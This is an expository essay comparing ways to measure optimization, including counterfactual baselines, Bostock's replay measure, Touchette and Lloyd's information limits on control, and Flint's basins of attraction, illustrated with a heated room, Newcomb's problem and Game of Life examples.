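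We also have to say how much of the program we are changing. If we suppose only that it returned 0 for an input of 20°C, it starts to warm both rooms again after one step, because its output for 18.5°C is still 2.1. To keep the heaters off all night, we have to suppose that it returns 0 for every temperature the rooms pass through.

### Measuring from the outside

An outside observer can reply that measuring a device never requires supposing a contradiction. We can unplug the thermostat and connect another one, and the old program still returns 1.9 for an input of 19. The five-and-ten problem is just as easy from the outside, because we can substitute an agent that takes the $10 and see that it gets $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we can do this because we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, a division that Flint rejects in *The ground of optimization*.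 Someone measuring a thermostat can usually start with that division, although an agent working out the consequences of its own actions can't.

I think this reply is right for most controllers. If the wall between our two rooms let heat through, replacing one thermostat would also cool the other room a little, and the second thermostat would turn up the heat. We could observe both effects in an ordinary experiment. The reply is harder to defend when copies or predictions of the controller affect the result.

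Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman and her perfect psychological twin, who choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both cooperate, and we want to know how much the woman gained by her choice. If we change only her action, she would have received $1,000 more, so cooperating cost her $1,000. If we instead suppose that the reasoning she shares with her twin had reached the other conclusion, both would have defected, so cooperating gained her $999,000.

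We can get the second figure without a contradiction by replacing both women with people who defect. We can likewise replace both thermostats, as long as we give them the same random command when we calculate the score in bits. So we don't need logical counterfactuals to handle copies, but we do have to find all the copies and decide whether to replace them together.

When a predictor is involved, it matters when we replace the agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the open one. Suppose the agent takes only the closed box. If we replace that action after the prediction, the agent would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If the agent's program had given the other answer,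 the prediction would probably have changed too, and the expected winnings would have fallen from $990,000 to $11,000.

Replacing the whole agent before the prediction also gives $11,000 if the predictor studies the replacement. But if she works from a copy of the original program that she saved last year, she would predict that the replacement will leave the open box, and the replacement's expected winnings would be $991,000. To get $11,000, we would have to change her copy too. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to agents that imagine using a different program rather than producing a different output. We still need to know how everyone who predicts the original program would respond.

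Exact copies are easier to define than near copies. Two thermostats from different makers might run different code but send the same commands between 15 and 25°C, so whether they count as copies depends on whether the rooms stay in that range. Meulemans and colleagues note that AI agents built from the same base model can also behave alike. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent's control over similar agents should fall as the similarity decreases, but they don't know how to calculate this. If we replace only one of two similar AI agents, we may miss the effects of what they have in common, but replacing both also removes the effects of their differences.

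## Cutting the feedback while keeping the controller's actions

Every baseline so far removes the controller or changes what it does. In a 2022 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, J. Bostock proposed keeping the controller's actions and removing only its ability to respond. To get this replay baseline for a thermostat, we record the commands from the actual run, change something about the room, and play the same commands back to the heater.

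Replay avoids the puzzle about deterministic programs because we don't have to suppose that the program gave a different answer. The program still returns 1.9 for an input of 19, but the heater now follows a recording. We still have to change something else, because otherwise the same commands in the same room would produce the same run, and every controller would score 0 bits by Yudkowsky's formula.

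### Three versions of one run

Bostock compares three worlds:

- **W** is the actual world.
- **X** is a world in which one earlier variable is slightly different and the controller responds as usual.
- **Y** is a world with the same small difference, or nudge, in which the controller repeats its actions from W.

Let w, x and y be the values of some later quantity in these worlds, such as the final temperature of a room. The score is

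Op = −ln |(x − w) ÷ (y − w)|

in the limit of a very small nudge. The top of the fraction is the difference the nudge makes with feedback, and the bottom is the difference it makes without. The score is positive if feedback shrinks the effect of the nudge and negative if feedback enlarges it. Bostock uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Bostock's simplest thermostat removes a fraction k of the gap between the room and its target at each step, and nothing else affects the temperature. If we nudge the room by one degree, the thermostat leaves 1 − k degrees of the nudge after one step and (1 − k)ᵗ degrees after t steps. If the heater repeats its original commands, the whole degree remains. The score is therefore

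Op = −ln (1 − k)ᵗ = −t ln(1 − k)

With k = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this is about 10 nats. Doubling k to 0.02 gives about 20.

In our heated room, the thermostat sent 1.5 at every step and the temperature stayed at 20°C. Suppose the room had started at 21°C. At each step, the room keeps 0.9 of any deviation from 20°C and the thermostat removes another 0.4 of it, so half of the deviation remains with feedback. If we replay the recorded commands instead, 0.9 of it remains after each step.

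| Step | With feedback | With replayed commands | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5°C | 20.9°C | 0.85 bits |
| 2 | 20.25°C | 20.81°C | 1.7 bits |
| 3 | 20.13°C | 20.73°C | 2.5 bits |
| 10 | 20.001°C | 20.35°C | 8.5 bits |

The thermostat scores log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits, per step. This excludes the part of the nudge that would have disappeared anyway as heat leaked out through the walls.

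The score doesn't depend on the temperature scale, because changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both differences by the same factor. A nonlinear scale also makes no difference if the nudge is small enough. This is an improvement on counting outcomes, where the score for a cube depended on whether we measured its edges or its volume. But the score doesn't depend on the target either. A thermostat that held the room at 18°C with the same strength would also score 0.85 bits per step, even if we wanted the room at 20°C.

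### Choosing what to nudge

We still have to choose which variable to nudge, and the score can depend heavily on that choice. If a lasting draught cools the room by an extra 0.1 degrees per step, the temperature settles 0.2 degrees lower with feedback and 1 degree lower with replayed commands. The score then settles at log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, instead of growing with every step. If we nudge the thermometer's reading but not the room, the error changes the real thermostat's commands but not the replayed ones. The bottom of the fraction is then zero, and the score is minus infinity.

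The size of the nudge matters when the heater reaches its limits. Our heater can't add more than 3 units per step, so it runs at full power whenever the room is below 16.25°C. If the room starts at 5°C, it takes five steps to reach 17.3°C. A small nudge to the temperature during those steps wouldn't change any command, so the thermostat scores 0 bits for what most people would consider its most useful work.

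Bostock found the same thing with a thermostat that aims for 25°C and can move the temperature by at most one degree per unit of time. It scores zero until the room gets close to the target. To fix this, Bostock took 1 minus the ratio of the two differences and added this up over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45°C. After 10 units of time the total was 19.96. This makes sense because rooms that start at 5 and 45°C reach 15 and 35°C, so a gap of 40 degrees has shrunk to 20. Halving the heater's power halved the total to 9.98, while halving the width of the zone around the target where the heater eases off hardly changed the total. This seems a better measure of a heater with limited power, but it requires choosing a range of starting temperatures.

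Infinite scores can also return. Suppose we strengthen our thermostat's response to each degree of error:

| Response per degree | What remains of a one-degree nudge after one step | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 degrees | 0.85 bits |
| 0.9 | Nothing | Infinite |
| 1.4 | −0.5 degrees | 0.85 bits |
| 2 | −1.1 degrees | −0.29 bits |

The third thermostat overshoots, turning a warm room cold, but it scores the same as the first because the sign doesn't affect the score. The fourth overshoots so much that the swings grow.

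Bostock also ran into the problem of signs in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid:

da/dt = 10(b − a)

db/dt = a(ρ − c) − b

dc/dt = ab − (8/3)c

With ρ = 0.8, all three variables settle at zero. Bostock treated a as the controller, nudged c, and found that for a short time the differences with and without feedback had opposite signs. Their ratio is then negative, so its logarithm is not a real number. Taking the ratio's absolute value gives a real logarithm, but it treats an overshoot as a correction.

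When Bostock nudged b instead, the scores were negative, even though everything was approaching zero. Bostock found this hard to interpret, but it follows from the equations near zero. A nudge to b fades at a rate of 1 per unit of time if a repeats its original values, but at only about 0.18 if a can respond, because a follows b and then pushes b further in the same direction. The system is stable despite the feedback through a, so a negative score seems right.

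With ρ = 28 the system is chaotic, and the scores fluctuated wildly and tended to become negative. This is because small differences in b and c grow when a can respond, as they do in any chaotic system, but the equations for b and c shrink them when a repeats its original values. When Bostock replayed a for only the first 10 units of time, a had a limited effect on the score. Making the nudge 100 times smaller left the scores mostly unchanged, so they didn't seem to result from its particular size.

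### Answers to somebody else's sequence

Slight nudges don't make sense for a choice among a few symbols, such as the next word in a text, so Bostock uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for these cases. The entropy of n equally likely outcomes is log₂ n bits, and it is lower if some outcomes are more likely than others.

In an early example, a room and a thermostat each have three possible states, and all nine combinations are equally likely at first. Bostock runs the system for one step, then compares two versions of the next. In one, the thermostat keeps the state it reached in response to the room. In the other, Bostock redraws its state independently of the room. The final entropy is 1.0 bits in the first version and 2.1 in the second, so the connection between room and thermostat reduces entropy by 1.1 bits. Redrawing the state adds 0.8 bits before the second step begins, and Bostock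 also considers subtracting this, which leaves 0.3. A cruder thermostat scores zero because it only moves the room through a cycle of states.

In 2024 Bostock applied the idea to small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, using five networks at each of four sizes from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. The networks first learned to continue a sequence that alternates between numbers from 0 to 7 and numbers from 8 to 15. A formula calculates each number from the 16 before it, except that 2% of the numbers are random. The networks then chose the higher numbers themselves, and reinforcement learning rewarded them if the formula's next number was 0, 2, 4 or 6. Bostock repeated this training rewarding two numbers (0 and 4) and rewarding six (all but 3 and 7).

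Bostock cut the feedback by taking a network's answer to one sequence and putting it at the end of other sequences. The score was the increase in the entropy of the next number. Each calculation used 200 sequences, and Bostock averaged the results of ten calculations.

Larger networks got more good outcomes and higher scores. Bostock also worked out what score to expect from the success rate. If a fraction p of outcomes are good, a network succeeds a fraction s of the time, and it has no preferences among the good outcomes or among the bad ones, then

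Op ≈ s ln(s ÷ p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s) ÷ (1 − p))

With half the outcomes good and a 90% success rate, this gives 0.37 nats. The formula predicted most scores well, but some networks scored below it, which shouldn't happen in theory. This is probably partly because the formula assumes all eight numbers are equally likely without feedback.

A score far above the prediction suggests that a network is optimizing for something narrower than the reward. Suppose six of the eight outcomes are good, and 85% of the time a network produces a 2, which is good, and the rest of the time a 3, which is bad. Its 85% success rate predicts only 0.03 nats, but its score is 1.66 nats because it has almost eliminated the other six outcomes.

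Bostock tested this by scoring the networks on each other's tasks. Those that had learned to aim for 0 and 4 also did well when 0, 2, 4 and 6 counted as good, sometimes better than networks of similar size trained on that task. But their scores were higher than their success rates predicted, which revealed that they had learned a different task. The result is encouraging, although with only eight possible outcomes it is easy to see which ones a network avoids. Bostock also had the networks estimate their own scores by predicting the next number themselves. Their estimates tended to be too low, especially when they had trained with few good outcomes.

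### How much a controller has to know

If a controller's advantage comes from responding to the state of the world, it has to have some information about that state. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much each bit of information can help:

ΔH(with sensing) ≤ ΔH(best without sensing) + I(X; C)

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, C is the controller's choice of action, and ΔH is the amount by which the controller reduces the system's entropy. I(X; C) is the mutual information between X and C, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. So for each bit it gathers, the controller can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best control without sensing can remove.

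The simplest example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The controller can leave the state alone or switch it. Without sensing, neither action reduces the entropy, because the two states are still equally likely afterward. A controller that can read the state switches it whenever it is 1, so the system always ends at 0. This controller gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy.

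Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a second proof that shows where the limit comes from:

1. Once a controller has chosen an action, it is doing what a controller without sensors could do, but it starts from a narrower range of possible states.
2. From that narrower range, it can't remove more entropy than the best action without sensing could remove from the most favourable starting range.
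3. Averaged over its choices, then, it can remove the entropy that its information had already removed from our picture of the state, plus that maximum.
4. Anyone who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the total can't be larger for them.

*Proof Explained* sets out the same argument with an environment before the action, an action and an environment afterwards, and works through further examples.

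To check the limit in our room, suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a narrow range. In one step the thermostat halves the width of the range, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Any fixed command leaves 90% of the width, which removes 0.15 bits. The thermostat must therefore have at least 0.85 bits of information about the temperature. Its score per step on Bostock's measure is also 0.85 bits.

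A controller can waste the information it gathers. Suppose the sensor in the two-state example is wrong one time in ten. If both states are equally likely, the sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information, and acting on it removes 0.53 bits of entropy. If the state is already 0 nine times out of ten, the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits, but a controller that always acts on the reading removes no entropy, because the state still ends at 1 with probability 0.1. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra entropy it removes divided by the information it gathers, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

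When a sensor's errors are normally distributed, a controller does best by correcting only part of the measured deviation. If the temperature's variance is three times that of the sensor's errors, the sensor supplies 1 bit of information. A controller that corrects the whole measured deviation removes 0.79 bits, while one that corrects three quarters of it removes the full bit.

The limit also explains how much sensing a controller needs to hold an unstable system in place. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation, x(next) = rx(1 − x) with r = 3.7825, which has an unstable resting point near 0.736. Their controller adjusted r slightly whenever x came close to that point. It held x there from step 50 to step 150, when they switched it off and the chaotic motion returned at once.

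Near the resting point, small differences grow by a factor of 1.78 at each step if r stays fixed. This adds 0.83 bits of uncertainty per step, so the controller has to gather at least that much information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. With the controller on, small differences shrink to 0.42 of their size at each step. Bostock's measure would therefore give it about 2.1 bits per step. Replaying its commands without feedback would soon fail to keep x near the resting point.

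Like Bostock's measure, the theorem doesn't involve a preference ordering, so a controller that reliably ends at the worst possible state removes as much entropy as one that reliably ends at the best.

### How much one bit can unlock

In Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, "best without sensing" means the maximum over every possible starting distribution, which can be much larger than the best result from the actual one.

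Suppose a ball is equally likely to be at any of 2,048 points on a table, half on the left and half on the right. We can tilt either half so that a ball on that side rolls into a cup. If we can't see the ball, we catch it half the time, and otherwise it is still at one of 1,024 points. The entropy of its position falls from 11 bits to 6. If we learn which side the ball is on, we always catch it, and the entropy falls to zero. One bit of information lets us remove 6 more bits of entropy than we could without it.

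This doesn't break the limit, because a controller without sensors could remove about 10 bits if the ball were certain to start on the left. But adding the number of bits observed to the best blind result from the actual starting position doesn't always give an upper limit.

John Wentworth asked a related question: how many bits of optimization can a system gain from each bit it observes? In his version, we give a system a random goal, let it act, and measure how much we can learn about the goal from the outcome. The more precisely the system can steer towards different outcomes, the more we learn. Wentworth conjectured that N extra bits of observation would allow at most N extra bits of optimization.

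The two-state system fits the conjecture. It can't affect the chance of either outcome without observing the state, but with that one bit of observation it can produce whichever outcome its goal requires, which is one bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample. Suppose a system can set a million bits of the outcome, but only if it also supplies a random 50-bit password. Without the password, it has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing correctly, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. Observing the password lets it control all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add almost a million bits of optimization.

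Knowing a single bit can let a system control any number of additional bits. Suppose a system writes a 1,001-bit message, which gets through only if its last bit matches a hidden one. A system that knows the hidden bit can control the other 1,000, but one that doesn't know it loses half its messages, so it controls only about 500 bits on average. Doubling the message's length roughly doubles the gain from knowing the hidden bit.

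These cases depend on somebody having already arranged the world like a lock. But computers and bank accounts work this way, so a controller that observes little of the world may still have a lot of power over it.

### Observed and expected variation

Psychologists who study control had a related measure well before Bostock. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that living things act in order to keep what they sense close to a preferred value, which he calls a reference. This idea became the basis of perceptual control theory. Researchers in this tradition measure control by its stability:

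stability = expected variation ÷ observed variation

The expected variation is how much the controlled quantity would have varied if nobody had tried to control it. A stability of 1 means no control, and larger values mean better control.

Mindreadings' *Nature of Control* lets visitors use a mouse to keep a cursor under a target while a hidden disturbance pushes the cursor about. When visitors do this well, the correlation between the mouse and the disturbance is usually stronger than −0.99, although they can't see the disturbance. The correlation between the mouse and the cursor, which they can see, is usually between −0.2 and 0.2.

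An advantage of stability is that we can measure it without knowing the goal. If a visitor keeps the cursor an inch to the right of the target, the average distance from the target is large, which suggests poor control. The stability is also large, and correctly indicates good control. However, we have to know which quantity to watch, and a thermostat set to the wrong temperature would still have high stability.

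In Powers's own experiments, practised participants used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen. He describes the strength of their feedback by its loop gain, which is how far the participant's response moves the bar for each unit of change in the bar's position. The gain was typically at least 30 in the correcting direction, and a gain of 30 leaves 1/31, or about 3%, of a disturbance. If the participants had instead repeated the movements they made with no disturbance, all of it would have remained. On Bostock's measure, this 31-fold difference is log₂ 31, or about 5 bits.

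Suppose our heated room gets a new random disturbance at every step. If the heater stays at its usual 1.5, the variance of the temperature is 3.9 times what it is with the thermostat, so the stability is 3.9. If we instead replay the thermostat's commands from a different night, the stability is 6.2. The recording makes the room less steady than a constant command does because it contains corrections for draughts that are no longer there. Similarly, in the tracking task, a good controller's actions are almost a mirror image of the disturbance, so replaying them against a new disturbance is like adding a second one. If we replayed the thermostat's commands against the disturbances of the same night, the run would be identical to the original and the stability would be exactly 1.

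We therefore have to specify the replay baseline almost as fully as a random one, stating which run the recording comes from and what has changed since that run.

### Plans that need no correction

Suppose an engineer works out that our room needs 1.5 units of heat per step and fixes the heater at that level. With no disturbances, the room stays at exactly 20°C. Bostock's measure gives the heater 0 bits because its output would be the same after any nudge. A good plan that works the first time therefore scores nothing, and an unguided shell that hits its target because someone spent a month calculating the shot scores no better than one fired at random.

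Bostock saw a version of this in the 2024 experiment. When the networks' answers were put into the wrong sequences, they still led to good outcomes fairly often, because some numbers tend to be followed by good ones whatever came before. A network can increase its reward by learning to prefer those numbers. The comparison doesn't count this increase, because the preference works equally well without feedback.

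The objection is weaker if the nudge comes before the planning. Suppose the weather had been slightly colder when the engineer did the calculation, so that the 0.5 in the room's equation was 0.4. The engineer would have chosen 1.6, and the room would still have stayed at 20°C. Replaying the old setting of 1.5 would have left it at 19°C. For this nudge, the engineer's score is infinite. Planning is also a response to information, but it happens earlier, so whether a planner gets credit depends on whether we count planning as part of the controller and on when we apply the nudge.

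Even so, the measure leaves out any part of the result that doesn't depend on feedback. Its defenders can reply that it isolates one component of optimization, and that we can measure the rest separately. Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of half a degree affect the room at every step, and the thermostat has brought it to within half a degree of 20°C. A heater with random commands would do this about 17% of the time, so the thermostat scores 2.5 bits by Yudkowsky's formula. A heater fixed at 1.5 would do it about 34% of the time. Replacing random commands with the right constant one, which the engineer's calculation can supply, therefore accounts for 1 bit. The other 1.6 bits, allowing for rounding, can come only from responding to the temperature.

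## Varying the starting point instead of the controller

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization by treating the controller and everything around it as a single physical system and varying its starting state. This leaves the controller unchanged, whereas the replay baseline keeps the controller's actions but removes its responses.

Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set within it. It must also keep heading for that target set after perturbations, which are changes someone makes to its state during the run. Our heated room qualifies if the target set is every temperature within half a degree of 20°C. The thermostat gets the room there from 5°C or 35°C, and brings it back if someone briefly opens a window.

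If we vary the starting point, we don't have to remove the heater, say what it would do if it were idle, or even decide where the heater ends and the room begins.

### A program that recovers from interference

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2:

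x(next) = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

From a guess of 1, the program moves to 1.004 and eventually settles at 1.41421. If we pause it halfway and change the guess to 5, it still settles at 1.41421. Most software doesn't recover like this. If we overwrote an important variable while a web server was answering a request, the server would probably crash or send the wrong page.

Flint says the first guess can be any number whatsoever, but the formula gives a narrower basin.

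| First guess | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| Anything between 0 and about 15.87 | √2 |
| 0 | 0, because the slope there is zero |
| −1 | −√2 |
| 16 | −√2 |
| 22 | √2 |
| 23 | Nowhere, because the guesses grow without limit |

Watching the program go from 1 to √2 would show none of this. We found the edges of the basin by working out where other guesses would have led, so the definition still relies on counterfactuals. These counterfactuals are about other starting points and disturbances instead of what would happen without the controller.

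### A ball, a valley and a robot

Flint also considers a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if we move or push it on the way, but a barrier across the slope stops it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the basin and the target stay the same, but a capable robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, which increases with the number of kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and with their size.

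The robot also adds weaknesses. Changing one bit in its memory could disable it, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the highest point. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change like this gives it a new target set and it remains an optimizing system. A ball in an empty valley isn't retargetable, because we would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball settles.

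Our room shows the same difference in degree. A heater fixed at 1.5 also brings the room to 20°C from any starting temperature, though more slowly than the thermostat, so the two systems have the same basin and the same target. But with the fixed heater, a steady draught that cools the room by more than 0.05 degrees per step pushes it out of the target range, while the thermostat keeps the room in range for draughts of up to 0.25 degrees per step. On a calm night that starts at 20°C, both rooms stay at exactly 20°C, so their temperature records are identical.

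We can open a window tomorrow night and see what happens. That wouldn't tell us how last night would have gone without the heater, but it is good evidence about a tendency if the room hasn't changed. A missile can't fly twice, so we would need other missiles of the same type.

Requiring a tendency also helps with the complaint that we could call any outcome the target after the fact. Suppose some billiard balls bounce around a table and come to rest in a certain arrangement. If we had moved one of them by a few inches, they would have stopped somewhere else, so that arrangement wasn't a target in Flint's sense. Similarly, a satellite that we push doesn't return to its old orbit, so that orbit wasn't a target either.

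A critical review of *The ground of optimization* points out that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin moves it to another point from which, by definition, it reaches the target. The reviewer adds that the definition is close to that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, which studies systems whose state changes over time by a fixed rule. Flint acknowledges the connection.

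The reviewer's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, our thermostat would make a cold room colder, while a person at the controls would soon notice the problem. The reviewer argues that if we ignore this ability, the risks from optimization include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from the risks of AI. This seems a good reason not to equate optimization with agency, but it is less of a problem when measuring a thermostat.

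### Altair's three quantities

Flint describes robustness without giving a formula for it. Altair's approach gives numbers, and one of them also depends on varying the starting state. Altair's introductory *Draft* calls Yudkowsky's score the absolute optimization of a state, and the increase in it from one state to another the relative optimization. If p(x) is the probability of a state at least as good as x, then:

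- **Relative optimization** from x to y = log₂(p(x) ÷ p(y))

Relative optimization is negative if the system moves down the ranking. Altair expects it to be more useful than absolute optimization, partly because even a random state usually has some absolute optimization. With eight equally likely states, the average is 1.09 bits.

Some systems move up the ranking by default, as a ball does if we prefer low positions. Altair therefore defines a third quantity, which compares the run with what the system does from other starting states:

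- **Counterfactual optimization** of a run = its relative optimization − the average relative optimization over a set of starting states

Suppose a system has eight equally likely states, from A (the worst) to H (the best). After an hour, it has moved to A if it started anywhere from A to D, and to H if it started anywhere from E to H. We watch it go from E to H. E has 1 bit of absolute optimization and H has 3, so the relative optimization is 2 bits. The counterfactual optimization depends on which other starts we average over:

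| Set of starting states | Average relative optimization | Counterfactual optimization of the run from E |
|---|---|---|
| E alone | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| E to H | 1.15 bits | 0.85 bits |
| All eight | 0.41 bits | 1.59 bits |
| A to E | 0.14 bits | 1.86 bits |

All four rows describe the same run. Each set of starts can be justified for some purpose. For example, E to H is the basin of the best state, and A to E contains every start at least as bad as the actual one.

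A run that starts and ends at H has a relative optimization of zero, so it scores −0.41 bits against all eight states. Our thermostat has the same problem on a night that starts at 20°C. It also had this problem when we used the starting state as the baseline.

Averaging over starting states can also give a more reliable controller a lower score. Suppose we improve the system so that it reaches H from all eight states. The run from E is unchanged, but its score falls from 1.59 bits to 0.09 because the average now includes the controller's successes from all the other states. To give the controller credit for those successes, we would need to include starting states in which it is missing or broken, which is the removal baseline with the removal written into the starting state.

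### How small a target?

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't specify how small. If the target contains every state in the basin except one, the system technically moves to a smaller set, though hardly anyone would call this optimization.

We could instead report the ratio of the basin's size to the target's. If the basin runs from 5 to 35°C and the target is one degree wide, the ratio is 30, or 4.9 bits. But in our equation for the room, the temperature returns to 20°C from any starting point, so the basin and the ratio are both infinite. To get a finite number, we have to decide which temperatures are possible, just as we did when listing outcomes.

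An all-or-nothing target also ignores how far the system misses. A room at 20.6°C fails as completely as one at 5°C. The reviewer would prefer a utility function, which can distinguish between them.

Another difficulty is that some optimizers have no natural starting point. To minimize x² − 6x + 10, a program can differentiate it, solve 2x − 6 = 0 and return 3, without making a guess. Counting the computer's initial memory as the starting point would not distinguish this program from one that simply writes a 3 into memory, which also ends with the answer there, whatever the memory contained before. If we changed the 6 to an 8 after the differentiation, the solver would return 4 and never correct it. So the definition seems to fit processes that keep correcting themselves better than it fits optimization in general. That matters little here, because most controllers do keep correcting themselves,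 and Yudkowsky's formula already works well for the solver.

### The bottle cap

A bottle cap scores highly when we compare a capped bottle with an uncapped one. Daniel Filan used this example to challenge every definition that compares the world with and without something.

Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle isn't an optimizing system. Its basin and its target set both consist of the arrangements with all the water inside, so the system never moves to a smaller set. And if we put a drop outside the bottle, the drop has no tendency to go back in. A thermostat does count as an optimizing system on both points, because it brings a room from a wide range of temperatures into a narrow one and does so again after a disturbance.

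Counterfactual optimization can still give the cap a positive score. Suppose we give states with the water inside a probability of 1/4 and prefer them to all others, so they have 2 bits of absolute optimization. A full bottle lying on its side has a relative optimization of 0 if it has a cap, because it keeps its water, and −2 if it doesn't, because it loses it. The capped bottle scores 1 bit if we average over one bottle of each kind, but 0 if we average only over capped bottles.

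In the discussion of Filan's example, one commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that had its own manufacturing equipment and that no human could remove. The ordinary cap does the same job in far fewer circumstances, and the commenter thought this distinguished it from an optimizer. Another asked how to count and weight circumstances, since boulders outperform people at some tasks in most realistic circumstances. The ordinary cap stays on through almost everything that happens to a bottle in a fridge. It looks like a poor optimizer only when we give weight to unusual events, such as a determined person with a bottle opener.

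### Which part deserves the credit?

Filan also asked whether your liver is optimizing your bank balance, since you would earn very little without it. Flint replied that a person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system, but that we can't generally single out one part as the optimizer. Asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A tree is also an optimizing system, because it grows towards its full size and can regrow after we cut through its trunk, but no part of it optimizes the rest.

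Filan later found a case that favours this approach. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a decent Go player is trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them. If the player vanished or started making terrible moves, Shin would take over and play better. Removing the player would therefore improve their side's chances, which would suggest that the player is optimizing to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here because the game tends towards a win from many positions, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

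But that tendency belongs to the whole system, including Shin. If we want to know how much the player contributed, we face the same problem as with the two heaters that could each warm the room alone. The comparison between the two valleys has a similar limitation, because it shows what the robot adds only by considering the valley without it.

Altair's test for locating an optimizer is to alter parts of a system and see which alterations stop the optimization. The example is a glider gun in the Game of Life, a pattern that keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. Cells in the game are alive or dead and sit on a grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. The initial state determines everything that follows, as Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* explains. Altair proposed ranking boards by their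 number of gliders, flipping one cell, running the game for 1,000 generations and counting the gliders, then repeating this for every other cell. Altair expected most flips to remove either no gliders or nearly all of them, but published the proposal in 2023 without having run the experiment.

We can work through a smaller case by hand. Four live cells in a two-by-two square, called a block, stay as they are forever. If we kill any one of them, the other three bring it back in the next generation. The block is therefore a tiny optimizing system whose target is the complete square. If we flip one cell at a time, we get these results:

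| Cell we flip | Number of such cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own | 4 | The block repairs itself |
| A nearby dead cell | 16 | Everything dies |
| A nearby dead cell | 12 | The block turns into a different stable shape |
| Any other dead cell | All the rest | The block survives unchanged |

By this test, the optimizer is in 28 empty cells around the block and not in the block itself. Altair foresaw a similar problem, in which a change to blank cells might create a pattern that flies in and destroys the optimizer like an asteroid. Altair wouldn't count those cells as part of the optimizer, and hoped that flipping cells one at a time would avoid most such cases, but here one flip is enough to cause one. Killing two of the block's cells at once does locate the optimizer in the block, because the remaining two then die. So we need to choose carefully which changes to try,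 because the block repairs itself after the simplest changes to its cells and the test then misses it.

### Definitions under reversible laws

Altair now leads Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents. On its page *Defining optimization*, the group acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition. It counts even a very simple system with an attractor as an optimizer, and regards agents as the more interesting kind. It still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases.

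Another of its difficult cases is the ergodic system, whose state eventually passes through all the possibilities. It can't stay in a small target set forever, so the group suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a run. Flint similarly considered adding a time limit or an outside power source to the definition, because any sealed system eventually runs down.

Some recent research concerns what a system's success implies about its internal workings. The early 2026 programme in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* includes Winter Cross's "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured" and a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on a theorem that general agents contain models of the world. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their surroundings.

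*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control with a game. A computer picks one of 32 five-bit strings at random, and you enter one of your own. If they match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. Your aim is to make the output as predictable as possible. The output's entropy starts at 5 bits, and without seeing the computer's string you can lower it to 4.94 at best. Seeing one bit lets you lower it to 4.85, and seeing all five lets you lower it to zero. These entropies are calculated over all the possible starting strings, whereas in a single round a lucky guesser produces the same output as someone who saw the entire string.

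In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), Daniel C raises a problem with treating the controller and its surroundings as one closed system. If the laws of physics are reversible, two different microscopic states can never lead to the same later state, so an isolated system can't take many starting states to fewer final ones. In classical mechanics, a set of possible states keeps the same volume as the system evolves.

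For Flint's definition, this means the target set must be at least as large as the basin if every state in the basin leads into it. By that count, the ball in the valley fails the definition for the same reason as the bottle cap. The ball's position converges, but friction turns its energy into heat, and the motion of the molecules preserves the information about where it started. We can call the target set small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the molecules.

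Daniel C concludes that an agent can reduce the entropy of only part of the world, and describes three ways to do it. The agent can release waste heat into the environment. It can measure the part it wants to control and store the results in its own memory, which raises the memory's entropy. It can also use information it already has. For example, if an agent's memory contains a copy of a random string, it can use the copy to reset the original to zeros without increasing entropy anywhere else.

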